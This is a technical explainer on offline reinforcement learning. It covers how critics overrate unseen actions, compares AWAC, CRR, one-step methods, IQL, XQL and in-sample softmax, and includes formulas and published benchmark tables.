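The example assumes that the policy gives the unseen action a probability of 10%, while the ideal reweighted policy would give it zero. Wang, Novikov and colleagues proved that CRR also gives unseen actions zero probability when it stores a separate probability for every state and action.

A neural network only approximates the ideal policy. It produces similar outputs for similar states, so an action that is common in one state can gain some probability in a neighbouring state where it never appears in the data. With discrete actions, the usual output layer gives every action some probability.

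Continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, add a more systematic cause. The policy is often a Gaussian, a bell curve with one peak. Fitting it by weighted maximum likelihood to recorded actions $a_i$ with weights $w_i$ in one state gives

$$m=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sum_i w_i (a_i-m)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where m is the centre of the curve and σ its standard deviation. Suppose that drivers in the data avoid an obstacle by steering to −1 or to +1, equally often and with equal weights. The fitted Gaussian has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its most likely action is to drive straight ahead, which no driver did, and 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5. Weighting helps less than one might expect. If the weights raise the share of +1 to 88%, the centre moves to 0.76, but 32% of the samples still fall in that gap.

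The policy can assign probability to unseen actions because maximum likelihood heavily penalises it for making a recorded action improbable, but has no comparable penalty for assigning probability to actions between the recorded ones. Cetin and colleagues plotted an example from AWAC on a simulated running task. When the data came from several tasks, the weighted distribution had several peaks and the centre of the fitted Gaussian was far from where it should have been.

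Using a more flexible distribution is the obvious remedy, but the results are mixed. Cetin and colleagues tried mixtures of five Gaussians and normalising flows, which are networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. AWAC's performance collapsed with both, even on data from a single task. They think the flexible policies fitted the recorded actions too closely early in training and then failed to follow the critic, which would make the Gaussian's crudeness useful. CRR, however, works well with a mixture of five Gaussians, and the form of the policy made little difference to it in the ablations in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023). Gaussian averaging clearly produces unseen actions, but these results don't show how much of the damage in practice comes from it.

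### Why a fixed dataset does not correct the error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) coined the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They expected the problem to be general, since practical datasets almost never cover every action in every state. Their method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model of the recorded actions and lets the policy choose among actions drawn from that model.

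Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, focused on how the error then spreads. Each target passes the error to an earlier state, where it can combine with new errors. They called the result bootstrapping error. Their method, BEAR, constrains which actions the targets may use. It learned robustly on continuous-control tasks from several kinds of data, including data from random and mediocre policies.

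Online learning tends to correct an overestimate because the policy tries the overrated action and observes the result. If the policy in the example could act, it would try the unseen action on about one in ten visits to s′ and receive 0. Training on that outcome, with a target of 0, would start to lower the rating of 5. Once the rating reached 0, the critic would value the detour at 0.9 and the policy would return to the direct action. Cetin and colleagues note that some overestimation can even be desirable online, because it encourages exploration.

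With a fixed dataset, no training example has the unseen action as its input, so its rating can change only as a side effect of fitting other actions. Such a change is as likely to make the rating worse as better. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help much. A million more visits to s′ would give a precise value for the recorded action, but the unseen action might still be rated 5.

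Nair and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using 15 expert demonstrations and 100 runs from a clone of the expert. Soft actor-critic, a standard online method that trains its policy directly on the critic's ratings, learned about as fast with these data as without them. When they first trained its policy by imitation, performance dropped as soon as reinforcement learning began. BEAR did much better before any online practice. When they loosened BEAR's constraint, a similar drop appeared, which is good evidence that the constraint had prevented it.

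Comparing CRR with D4PG, another online method, supports the same conclusion. Both use the same kind of critic, but D4PG trains its policy to maximise the critic's rating. The table gives some of the scores that Wang, Novikov and colleagues obtained.

| Task | Plain imitation | D4PG | CRR, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 386 | 855 | 664 |
| Walker, stand | 386 | 929 | 797 |
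| Humanoid, run | 382 | 1 | 586 |
| Humanoid, run down a corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 |

D4PG does best on the simple tasks, probably because the data cover most of the relevant actions. On the humanoid tasks, where an action sets dozens of joints at once, it fails completely. These scores come from the best saved version of each policy, chosen by testing in the simulator, so no saved version of D4PG did better. D4PG and CRR used networks of different sizes, but Wang, Novikov and colleagues had tried D4PG with CRR's network and it did worse.

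Many implementations limit the critic's overestimates by training two Q-functions and using the lower estimate. If a second critic gave the unseen action in the example a value of 1, the detour's estimate would fall from 1.4 to 1.0 and the policy would prefer the direct action. This fails when both critics overestimate the same action, which is quite possible because they are trained on the same data. A second critic does seem to help CRR. In the ablations in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removing it from an improved version of CRR lowered the score by 20.8%, more than any other change. This evidence is indirect, because a second critic can also reduce errors on recorded actions.

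### Repeated improvement on the same data

AWAC and CRR alternate between updating the critic and updating the policy many thousands of times. A single-round method instead trains a critic for the behaviour policy μ and then improves the policy once. Its critic targets can use the next action recorded in the log, so unseen actions never enter them.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the two approaches to test for iterative error exploitation. Their first illustration is a 15 × 15 gridworld. The top right corner gives a reward of 1. Cells along the left and bottom walls give rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The data are 100 runs of 100 steps each from a policy that acts optimally with probability 0.2 and at random otherwise.

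The learner is given the result of every move and estimates only the rewards. Each round evaluates the current policy and then applies the exponential formula to μ at a temperature of 0.1. If an action was tried four times at a wall cell, its average observed reward has a standard error of 0.5, so the action looks worth taking about 16% of the time. With 29 wall cells, some of these actions are almost certain to look worth taking by chance.

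The first round produced the best policy, and later rounds made it worse. Every round reweights μ rather than the previous policy, so the weights don't accumulate. The policy gets worse because, from the second round on, the critic's values are computed for a policy that heads for the overrated cells, which raises the value of everything on the way there. The gridworld's only source of error is noisy rewards, so it illustrates the effect of repeated rounds but not extrapolation error.

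For a more realistic test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained policies on standard robot datasets with one round, five rounds, or continual alternation. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | One round | Five rounds | Continual alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
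| Hopper, partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, half expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random policy | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One round was clearly better on data from partly trained policies. The version that kept alternating often improved at first and then got much worse, unless a strong penalty kept it close to μ. With that penalty, all three versions performed about equally.

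These policies were trained to maximise the critic's rating minus a penalty on KL divergence, rather than by advantage-weighted imitation. Both methods have the same exponential formula as their ideal solution, but these policies learn from the critic's ratings of actions they sample themselves, which exposes them to more unseen actions than copying the log does. They were also trained without the second critic that many implementations use. Both differences mean that AWAC would probably lose less from repetition than the table suggests. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested exponential weighting with one round, and it often beat published scores for iterative methods, but they reported no matching iterative version.

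#### Separating exploitation from a harder estimation problem

A critic could become less accurate over training just because the policy moves away from the data and becomes harder to evaluate. To separate this effect from exploitation, Brandfonbrener and colleagues saved policies at many points during continual alternation on HalfCheetah and trained a new critic from scratch for each one on newly sampled data. They then ran each policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs to estimate the true values.

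The new critics' squared errors grew as the policies moved away from μ, so the policies did become harder to evaluate. But the new critics did not tend to overestimate as the training critic did. If the policies had only been harder to evaluate, the new critics should have shown the same bias. This suggests that the policies had adapted to the mistakes of the critic that trained them.

This is the most direct evidence for iterative error exploitation in these experiments, but it comes from one dataset. The new critics had both new data and a new random start, so the control doesn't show which removed the bias. The evidence also concerns overestimation, not misranking.

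Wang, Novikov and colleagues found a related pattern in CRR itself. They used a strict filter that copies a recorded action only if the critic rates it above the best of several actions sampled from the policy. The share of recorded actions that passed rose as the policy's performance improved. It should have fallen, because fewer recorded actions are better than what an improved policy would do. They attribute the rise to the better policy raising the targets, which makes the estimates for recorded actions, including poor ones, too high. This fits the last step of the loop, in which recorded actions gain too much weight. However, the measurement doesn't show that the excess comes from unseen actions, and errors about recorded ones could also contribute.

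#### Why iteration wins on random data

On random data, repeated improvement roughly doubled the scores for HalfCheetah and, with five rounds, for Hopper. If μ, the policy that collected the data, acts at random, it usually fails to follow up on a good opening move, so a critic of μ assigns that move a low value. A second round evaluates a policy that follows up somewhat better, so the estimated value of the opening move rises. Bootstrapping carries accurate information back to earlier steps by the same route as errors.

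Random data also cover more actions, which leaves fewer large errors to exploit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed both effects in their gridworld by replacing the optimal component of the behaviour policy with the worst possible policy. The data then contained more visits to the noisy walls and fewer to the good corner, and several rounds did far better than one. But the advantage of iteration disappears quickly as the data improve. When they mixed data from random and partly trained HalfCheetah policies, a small share from the better policy was enough for one round to do better than several.

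### AWAC on a union of datasets

Wider coverage seems to have hurt AWAC in one experiment, although it should make the method safer. Cetin and colleagues collected data from simulated humanoids learning to stand, walk or run, and relabelled all the rewards for standing. AWAC learned to stand from each of the three datasets alone, but it scored close to zero when trained on all three combined, even though the combined data included every example from the separate datasets.

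The result held beyond the standing task. Averaged over the three humanoid tasks, AWAC's score fell from 70.6 on data from the matching task to 18.2 on the combined data, on a scale where 100 is the best return in the data.

Overrated unseen actions are a plausible explanation. AWAC's targets include the critic's values for such actions, and a critic that has to cover three kinds of movement might generalise wrongly from one to another. Cetin and colleagues also considered three other explanations: the policy stayed too close to poor data, the networks were too small, or the weights made the policy update too noisy. They tested each of the four with a matching remedy.

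With large networks, training five critics instead of two and penalising disagreement among them to reduce overestimation raised AWAC's total score over four simulated bodies from 355.9 to 367.3, where a perfect total would be about 400. Sampling the data in proportion to the weights, which removes one source of noise, did not improve on ordinary AWAC. Enlarging a network did improve the results, and an additional experiment identified which network's size mattered.

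| Policy network | Critic network | Humanoid score, combined data |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 26.4 |
| Large | Large | 78.2 |
| Large | Small | 88.3 |

Cetin and colleagues therefore blame the policy network, not the critic. In an earlier version of their study, they had credited network size in general. They think a small policy network fits the targets of early training and then loses its ability to adapt as the weights change. As evidence, they report that resetting the policy network every 300,000 steps on a running task improved the final score of a small policy but had no effect on that of a large one.

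A better critic can't be the main reason a larger policy helped AWAC. A larger policy could in principle improve the critic, since it can fit the recorded actions more closely and so put fewer unseen ones into the targets. But IQL, whose targets never use unseen actions, fell about as far as AWAC on the combined data and also recovered with a larger policy. AWAC's failure here looks like critic exploitation, but the evidence points to a policy that could not represent the weighted action distribution. A low score alone is therefore weak evidence about the critic.

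### When an unseen action is worth taking

An unseen action may be good. If the unseen action in the example were worth 5, the critic's estimate of 1.4 for the detour would be correct, and the policy would be right to prefer it. The log would be the same in both cases. Whether the rating can be trusted depends on how well the critic generalises from similar actions, which in turn depends on how well the data cover them.

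Cetin and colleagues tested this without changing the training. At each step they drew 50 actions from the trained policy and took the one the critic rated highest. The chosen action is almost never an exact copy of a recorded one, so performance on this test depends on how well the critic generalises.

| Data | AWAC's usual action | Highest rated of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, combined tasks and exploration | 86.7 | 95.6 |
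| Ant in a maze, varied goals | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| Humanoid, combined tasks | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Standard walking robots | 87.0 | 81.6 |

The critic's choice helped on the first two rows and hurt on the last two. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is how wide a range of actions each dataset covers. The data for the four-legged robot include runs from an agent that sought out novelty, and the maze data come from ants heading for many different goals, so both cover a wide range. The humanoid and walking data contain mostly purposeful movement and leave out many other actions.

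Data collected purely for exploration give stronger evidence that a policy can benefit from unseen actions. On such data, Cetin and colleagues compared AWAC with TD3+BC, which moves its policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest while pulling it back towards the recorded ones. TD3+BC scored 225.0 in total across three simulated bodies, against 189.8 for AWAC. With larger networks and ten critics, the totals were 245.7 and 214.8. TD3, the same method without the pull towards the data, beat AWAC with small networks (217.4) but fell to 180.5 with the larger ones. On these data, following the critic beyond the recorded actions could improve on AWAC's score, but it did so at both network sizes only when the policy was also pulled towards the recorded actions.

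## Learning values only from actions in the data

The simplest way to keep unseen actions out of the critic's targets is to use the action the recorded run took next. If a step led from s to s′ with reward r and the run continued with a′, the target is r + γQ(s′,a′). Researchers call this rule SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses. In the two-state example above, a SARSA critic would value the detour at 1 instead of 1.4, so the direct action, worth 1.2, would still have the higher value.

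### Evaluating the behaviour policy

A SARSA critic minimises the squared distance to its targets, so each estimate settles at the average of its targets. Since μ chose the next actions, the critic learns the value of μ. The single-round methods described above, usually called one-step methods, use this kind of critic.

This works surprisingly well on D4RL, the collection of offline datasets that includes the walking robots above. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their one-step method with the best published results of iterative methods. With exponential weights, the one-step method scored 94.1 on Hopper data with a mixed training history, where the best iterative result was 48.6. On random HalfCheetah data, it scored only 3.7, while the best iterative result was 35.4. Goo and Niekum (2021) proposed a different one-step method in *You Only Evaluate Once* and also found it competitive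 on part of D4RL.

Some of the reported advantage of one-step learning came from a mismatch in datasets. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the published scores of older methods came from an earlier version of the datasets, which generally gives lower scores. On the newer version, one-step learning totals 684.6 over nine locomotion datasets, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), an iterative method that trains its critic to give unseen actions low values, totals 698.5. The last section's comparison of one round with five rounds avoids this problem because Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all the variants themselves.

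One-step learning has a more basic limitation, the one that held it back on random data. The mistakes μ tends to make after an action lower the value that a critic of μ learns for it. In the earlier example, running the tests is worth 0.5 under μ and reading the linked discussion is worth 0.6, so a SARSA critic ranks the discussion higher. But a policy that runs the tests and always opens the source after a failed test succeeds 80% of the time. If the discussion is worth 0.6 whichever recorded action follows it, running the tests is the better choice.

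A one-step policy would learn to open the source if it reached the failed test, but also to avoid reaching it. It can't join a good beginning from one run to a good ending from another, a process researchers call stitching. The problem gets worse over long tasks. If success takes ten right choices in a row and μ makes each with probability one half, the value of the first right choice under μ is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, which a little noise in the critic would hide.

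Evaluating the improved policy and improving it again would solve this, but the usual way to evaluate a new policy is to bootstrap from actions it proposes, which reintroduces actions that aren't in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to get the benefit of repeated improvement without evaluating actions outside the data.

### How IQL works

IQL trains two critic networks, V(s) and Q(s,a). It fits V to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

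$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator **1**{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An action whose Q-value is above V(s) therefore gets weight τ, and one whose Q-value is below gets 1 − τ. The V(s) that minimises this loss is the expectile of the Q-values, the point at which

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\max(Q-V,0)\big]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\max(V-Q,0)\big]$$

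In the failed-test state, raising τ moves V from the mean of the recorded actions, 0.5, towards the value of the best one, 0.8.

| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

At τ = 0.9, for example, V is a weighted average of the action values. The weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for opening the source, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for editing at once and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for running the test again, so V = (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.3)/0.26 = 0.68.

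IQL then carries these values back one step with an ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The decision before the failed test now depends on τ. At τ = 0.7, running the tests is worth 0.56, still less than the discussion at 0.60. Above a τ of about 0.78, the critic stitches the two parts together and values running the tests more than the discussion.

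IQL takes the expectile over actions, in V, and the plain average over outcomes, in Q. Kostrikov and colleagues considered dropping V and fitting Q to the SARSA targets with the lopsided error, but rejected this because those targets vary with luck as well as with the choice of the next action. If an action leads to a state worth 1 half the time and to a state worth 0 otherwise, its value is 0.5, but the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 0.9. The expectile is too high here because the policy can't choose which of the two states follows.

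The last loss extracts the policy with the AWR objective given at the start, using Q(s,a) − V(s) as the advantage. V is now an expectile instead of a mean, but this doesn't change the relative weights of actions within a state. A high τ therefore changes which actions the policy copies only through the Q-values, which depend on V at later states.

Training alternates between the two critic losses, and policy extraction can run alongside or afterwards. The method also uses two common stabilisers. It keeps a slowly updated copy of Q, and it trains a second Q-function so that the lower of the two Q-functions' estimates can be used for V and the weights. Kostrikov and colleagues set τ = 0.7 and β = 1/3 for locomotion, and τ = 0.9 and β = 0.1 for AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Their paper gives β as inverse temperatures, 3 and 10. A million updates took them about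 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL.

### The limit as τ approaches 1

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that

$$\lim_{\tau\to1}V_\tau(s)=\max_{a:\ \mu(a|s)>0}Q^*(s,a)$$

where V_τ is the V that IQL learns at a given τ. Q* is the value of taking action a and then following the best policy that uses only actions μ might take. In the limit, then, IQL finds the best possible stitching of the recorded behaviour.

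The proof starts from the fact that an expectile of a bounded quantity rises with τ towards the largest value the quantity can take. Raising τ also raises V at later states, which raises the Q-values of the actions that lead to them, so V_τ(s) never falls as τ grows. V_τ(s) also can't exceed the maximum on the right, because an expectile is a weighted average of the values it summarises.

The result describes exact solutions of the two critic losses, with the losses averaged over the true μ and the true transitions, so it assumes that the networks fit perfectly and the data contain no sampling error. It also takes the support of μ (the actions μ might take in each state) as given. If μ takes an excellent action once in a million visits to a state, that action counts towards the maximum, although a log of ten thousand visits would almost certainly not contain it.

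In practice, developers avoid setting τ very close to 1. Kostrikov and colleagues note that optimisation becomes harder as τ rises, and treat τ as a setting to tune. *AlignIQL* (2024) also mentions that a large τ can give worse results. The best value depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* describes choosing it without access to the environment as a key challenge. The theorem concerns the limit as τ approaches 1, so it doesn't establish how good V is at τ = 0.7.

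### The 2021 experiments

Kostrikov and colleagues first tested stitching in a small U-shaped maze. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. A quarter of the time, it landed in a random state instead of the intended one. The data contained one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves, and the discount factor was 0.9. A one-step critic's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. With τ = 0.95, IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones.

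"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" then compares IQL with earlier methods on D4RL. On the same scale as before, expert-level total scores would be roughly 900 for locomotion and 600 for AntMaze.

| Method | Next action in the critic's targets | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | No critic | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| AWAC | From the current policy | 450.7 | 107.7 |
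| One-step, exponential weights | Recorded | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | From the current policy | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | From the current policy, with low values for unseen actions | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | Recorded, by expectile | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The medium and large AntMaze datasets contain few or no near-optimal runs, so a method has to stitch to do well. On the two datasets from the largest maze, IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5, while one-step learning scored 0 on both. A higher τ clearly helped IQL in these mazes, as one would expect if doing well depends on stitching.

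The table is much weaker evidence about whether unseen actions harm the critic. One-step learning and IQL both avoid evaluating these actions, so the gap between them on AntMaze measures how well each carries values back over many steps. AWAC's low locomotion score is consistent with unseen actions harming its critic, but TD3+BC also bootstraps from the current policy's actions and scores nearly as well as IQL on locomotion. CQL evaluates unseen actions too, yet it scores much higher than one-step learning on AntMaze.

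The methods also differ in many other ways. Kostrikov and colleagues took the one-step scores from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, and warn that these were obtained with very different batch and network sizes. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the original one-step implementation uses three layers of 1,024 units, whereas IQL uses two layers of 256. IQL also has a second Q-function, which the one-step method lacks. No two rows in the table differ only in the next action used in the targets, so the table can't isolate the effect of unseen actions.

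### IQL in recent work

These totals are five years old and do not show how IQL ranks today. In 2026, IQL appears mostly as a component of other methods. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses it to estimate rewards in a method that must also stay within safety limits. *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning* (2026) uses in-sample expectiles to regularise a critic, and reports significant improvements over existing methods across D4RL. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses an IQL critic to compare ways of extracting a policy.

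Plain IQL is therefore probably no longer among the highest-scoring methods on D4RL, but researchers still trust its critic enough to build on it. Even if every newer method scored higher, the AntMaze results would still be good evidence that a critic can stitch trajectories together without evaluating unseen actions.

### Other ways to estimate the best recorded value

The expectile is only one way to move from the mean towards the maximum. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, derived another, known as XQL, from the statistics of extreme values. When Q-learning repeatedly takes the largest of many noisy estimates, the errors tend towards a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, at least if they are independent. Fitting V under this assumption, instead of assuming the usual bell curve, gives the loss

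$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}-\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}-1\Big]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\big]$$

The result goes from the mean at large β to the maximum as β approaches zero. XQL differs from IQL mainly in how it fits V, since it keeps IQL's squared-error loss for Q and also extracts its policy by AWR.

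This V is also the highest value any policy can reach in the state after subtracting a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence from μ. At β = 0.1, the reweighted policy for the failed-test state succeeds 76% of the time and its penalty is 0.11, so V is 0.65. XQL's critic therefore evaluates the same policy that its weights define. In IQL, the developer chooses τ and β separately, so the critic's values may correspond to a policy that favors high-value actions much more or less strongly than the one AWR extracts.

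The exponential in XQL's loss can make training unstable. In *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*, Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) fitted a single number to artificial data and found that training collapsed when β was too small for the spread of the data. They replaced the exponential with the first few terms of its power series. Stopping at the second-order term gives ordinary squared error, which learns the value of μ, and adding more terms brings the method closer to XQL. They compare this truncation to IQL's practice of setting τ at 0.7 or 0.9 instead of close to 1, which also gives up some optimality for stability.

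They also doubt that real errors follow a Gumbel distribution, since one network produces the estimates for all states and actions. The formula for V above still holds, because it follows from the loss whatever the distribution of the errors, but fitting can be slower and less stable if the errors don't match a Gumbel distribution well.

With one set of hyperparameters per group of tasks, XQL scored a total of 725.3 on locomotion and 386.0 on AntMaze, compared with 692.4 and 378.0 for IQL. Tuning XQL separately for each dataset raised its AntMaze total to 420.9. This 34.9-point gain is more than four times XQL's 8.0-point lead over IQL before that tuning, so tuning mattered more on these mazes than the choice of loss.

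Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, give a more general account of in-sample learning, showing that it arises when the value being maximised includes a penalty for departing from μ. They call this implicit value regularization. On this view, IQL still constrains the policy, but implicitly, through how it learns values. They derive two algorithms from it, sparse Q-learning (SQL) and exponential Q-learning (EQL). In SQL, a sufficiently poor recorded action has no effect on V, whereas in IQL every recorded action valued below V pulls it down with weight 1 − τ. They report that sparsity makes their algorithms more robust than IQL on noisy data.

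Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that IQL's values depend on how often μ takes each action, and not just on which actions it takes. If good actions are rare in some state, the many poor ones drag the expectile down. Their alternative adds up the recorded actions without regard to frequency:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a:\ \mu(a|s)>0}e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

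The table shows how much this matters in the failed-test state. In the last column, the logged action is opening the source in only 2% of cases, editing at once in 60% and running the test again in 38%.

| Estimate of V | Source opened in 20% of cases | Source opened in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SARSA) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| XQL, β = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
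| In-sample softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best recorded action | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the skewed log, IQL at τ = 0.9 would again rank the discussion above running the tests, and τ would have to exceed about 0.98 to reverse the order. XQL has the same problem, but the softmax does not. The softmax value is slightly above the true maximum because its formula includes a bonus for spreading probability over several actions.

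Xiao and colleagues proved that repeated updates with the in-sample softmax converge when there are finitely many states and actions, and that the result approaches the in-sample maximum as β goes to zero. They note that convergence is harder to analyse for expectiles. However, computing the softmax's sum from logged actions requires dividing by μ(a|s), which the method has to estimate.

The algorithm built on the softmax is also less strictly in-sample than IQL, because it evaluates a learned policy by averaging Q over that policy's own actions. In the theory, those actions always stay within the support of μ, but a neural network policy may choose actions outside it.

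### What "never queries unseen actions" covers

The argument that in-sample learning removes the problem starts from the limits of earlier methods, which either keep the policy close to the data or push down the values of unseen actions. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that both approaches force a compromise between improving on the data and being misled by bad estimates, and that keeping actions likely under the data may still not prevent extrapolation. If training never evaluates an unseen action, the critic needs no such constraint and can still improve over many steps. Garg and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim for XQL, that avoiding samples from a policy network minimises extrapolation error.

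The claim accurately describes IQL's training losses, because training never feeds the Q-network an action from outside the log.

The claim does not cover how the networks generalise between similar states, which IQL depends on heavily. A state that occurs once in the data has one recorded action, and the expectile of a single number is that number whatever τ is. If every state occurred once and had its own V, IQL would learn the same values as SARSA. It can do better on continuous data only because the V-network gives similar states similar values, and so compares actions recorded in different states. Kostrikov and colleagues intend this, and say that generalisation lets IQL estimate the value of the best available action without querying it.

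This works well if similar states offer the same options. Suppose the log contains two kinds of failed test that look the same to the V-network. In one, the agent can open the source, and 80% of those runs end well. In the other, the failing function belongs to a library whose source is missing, and the only recorded action succeeds 30% of the time. If both are equally common, V at τ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 for both. The second state is worth 0.3, so V overrates it by 0.45, and the error carries over to the estimated value of every recorded action that leads there. Even though training evaluated only recorded actions, V for the second state reflects an action that isn't possible there.

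The Q-network still gives every unseen action a value, even though training never uses those values. Goo and Niekum show a case where a critic trained only on recorded actions nearly ignored its action input and behaved like V(s). Such a critic could rate a disastrous action about as high as a good one. They corrected this by sampling actions from outside the data during training and penalising the critic for rating them too high. An in-sample method can't do this, because it trains only on recorded actions.

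Whether these arbitrary values do harm depends on how the developer extracts the policy. Choi and colleagues trained policies from IQL critics using AWR and a second method, which pushed the policy towards the actions the critic rated highest while also pulling it back towards the data. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, AWR kept a high return at a temperature of about 0.67, while the other method failed at the same nominal setting. The comparison isn't exact, because the setting doesn't mean quite the same thing for both methods, but the result is what one would expect if IQL's critic is reliable on recorded actions and unreliable elsewhere.

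## Errors that remain on actions in the data

Unlike unseen actions, recorded actions have a training target. Each update pulls Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′), so a large overestimate would not last long. Smaller errors remain because the network fits its targets imperfectly, the recorded outcome may have been lucky, and V(s′) may itself be wrong. IQL then takes a high expectile of the estimates, which gives extra weight to the ones that are too high.

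### Maximising over noise

Suppose that all the recorded actions in a state are equally good, and that the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the estimates is then correct, but every expectile above 0.5 is too high. The amount m by which it is too high follows from the definition of the expectile:

$$\tau\,\big[\varphi(m)-m\,(1-\Phi(m))\big]=(1-\tau)\,\big[\varphi(m)+m\,\Phi(m)\big]$$

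where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(m) the probability of a value below m.

| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, in standard deviations of the error | 0 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.72 |

The largest of 100 such estimates is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so a moderate τ avoids most of the inflation that taking the maximum would cause. The table applies to states with many actions. With two equally common actions, the inflation is 0.23 standard deviations at τ = 0.7 and 0.45 at τ = 0.9, and with a single action there is none.

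Ordinary Q-learning, which takes an explicit maximum over actions, has long had the same problem. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in a simple example, and the bound grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

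The inflation is smaller when one action is clearly the best, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, checked this in a five-state problem with known values, adding noise to the estimates each time they computed a target. When the target used a maximum, the values settled above the true optimum. More noise increased the excess, and a wider gap between the two final rewards reduced it. The noise barely affected SARSA-style targets, which average over actions.

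#### How bootstrapping compounds the inflation

Write c for the inflation in the table and σ for the standard deviation of the critic's errors. Suppose V is too high by b in every state. The targets r + γV(s′) are then too high by γb, and so are the Q-values fitted to them. Adding a constant to every Q-value raises the expectile by the same constant, and the noise adds another cσ. The next V is therefore too high by γb + cσ, and the process settles where this equals b:

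$$b=\gamma b+c\,\sigma\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\frac{c\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, bootstrapping multiplies the inflation by 100, so with τ = 0.9, errors of 0.01 add 0.86 to every value. This is the worst case, because it assumes that runs never end and that all actions are equally good in every state. If a run has 20 steps left, the factor is (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ), or about 18.

*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates in Q-learning. The bounds allow overestimates to shrink more slowly, as one would expect if the maximum keeps selecting them. But these are upper bounds, so the errors in a particular training run may not show this difference, and the proof covers an explicit maximum rather than an expectile.

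#### When the inflation changes the ranking

Inflation that is equal everywhere mostly cancels in the advantages. Inflation changes the ranking of actions when one action leads to noisier estimates than another, or to a longer run with more steps that each add cσ.

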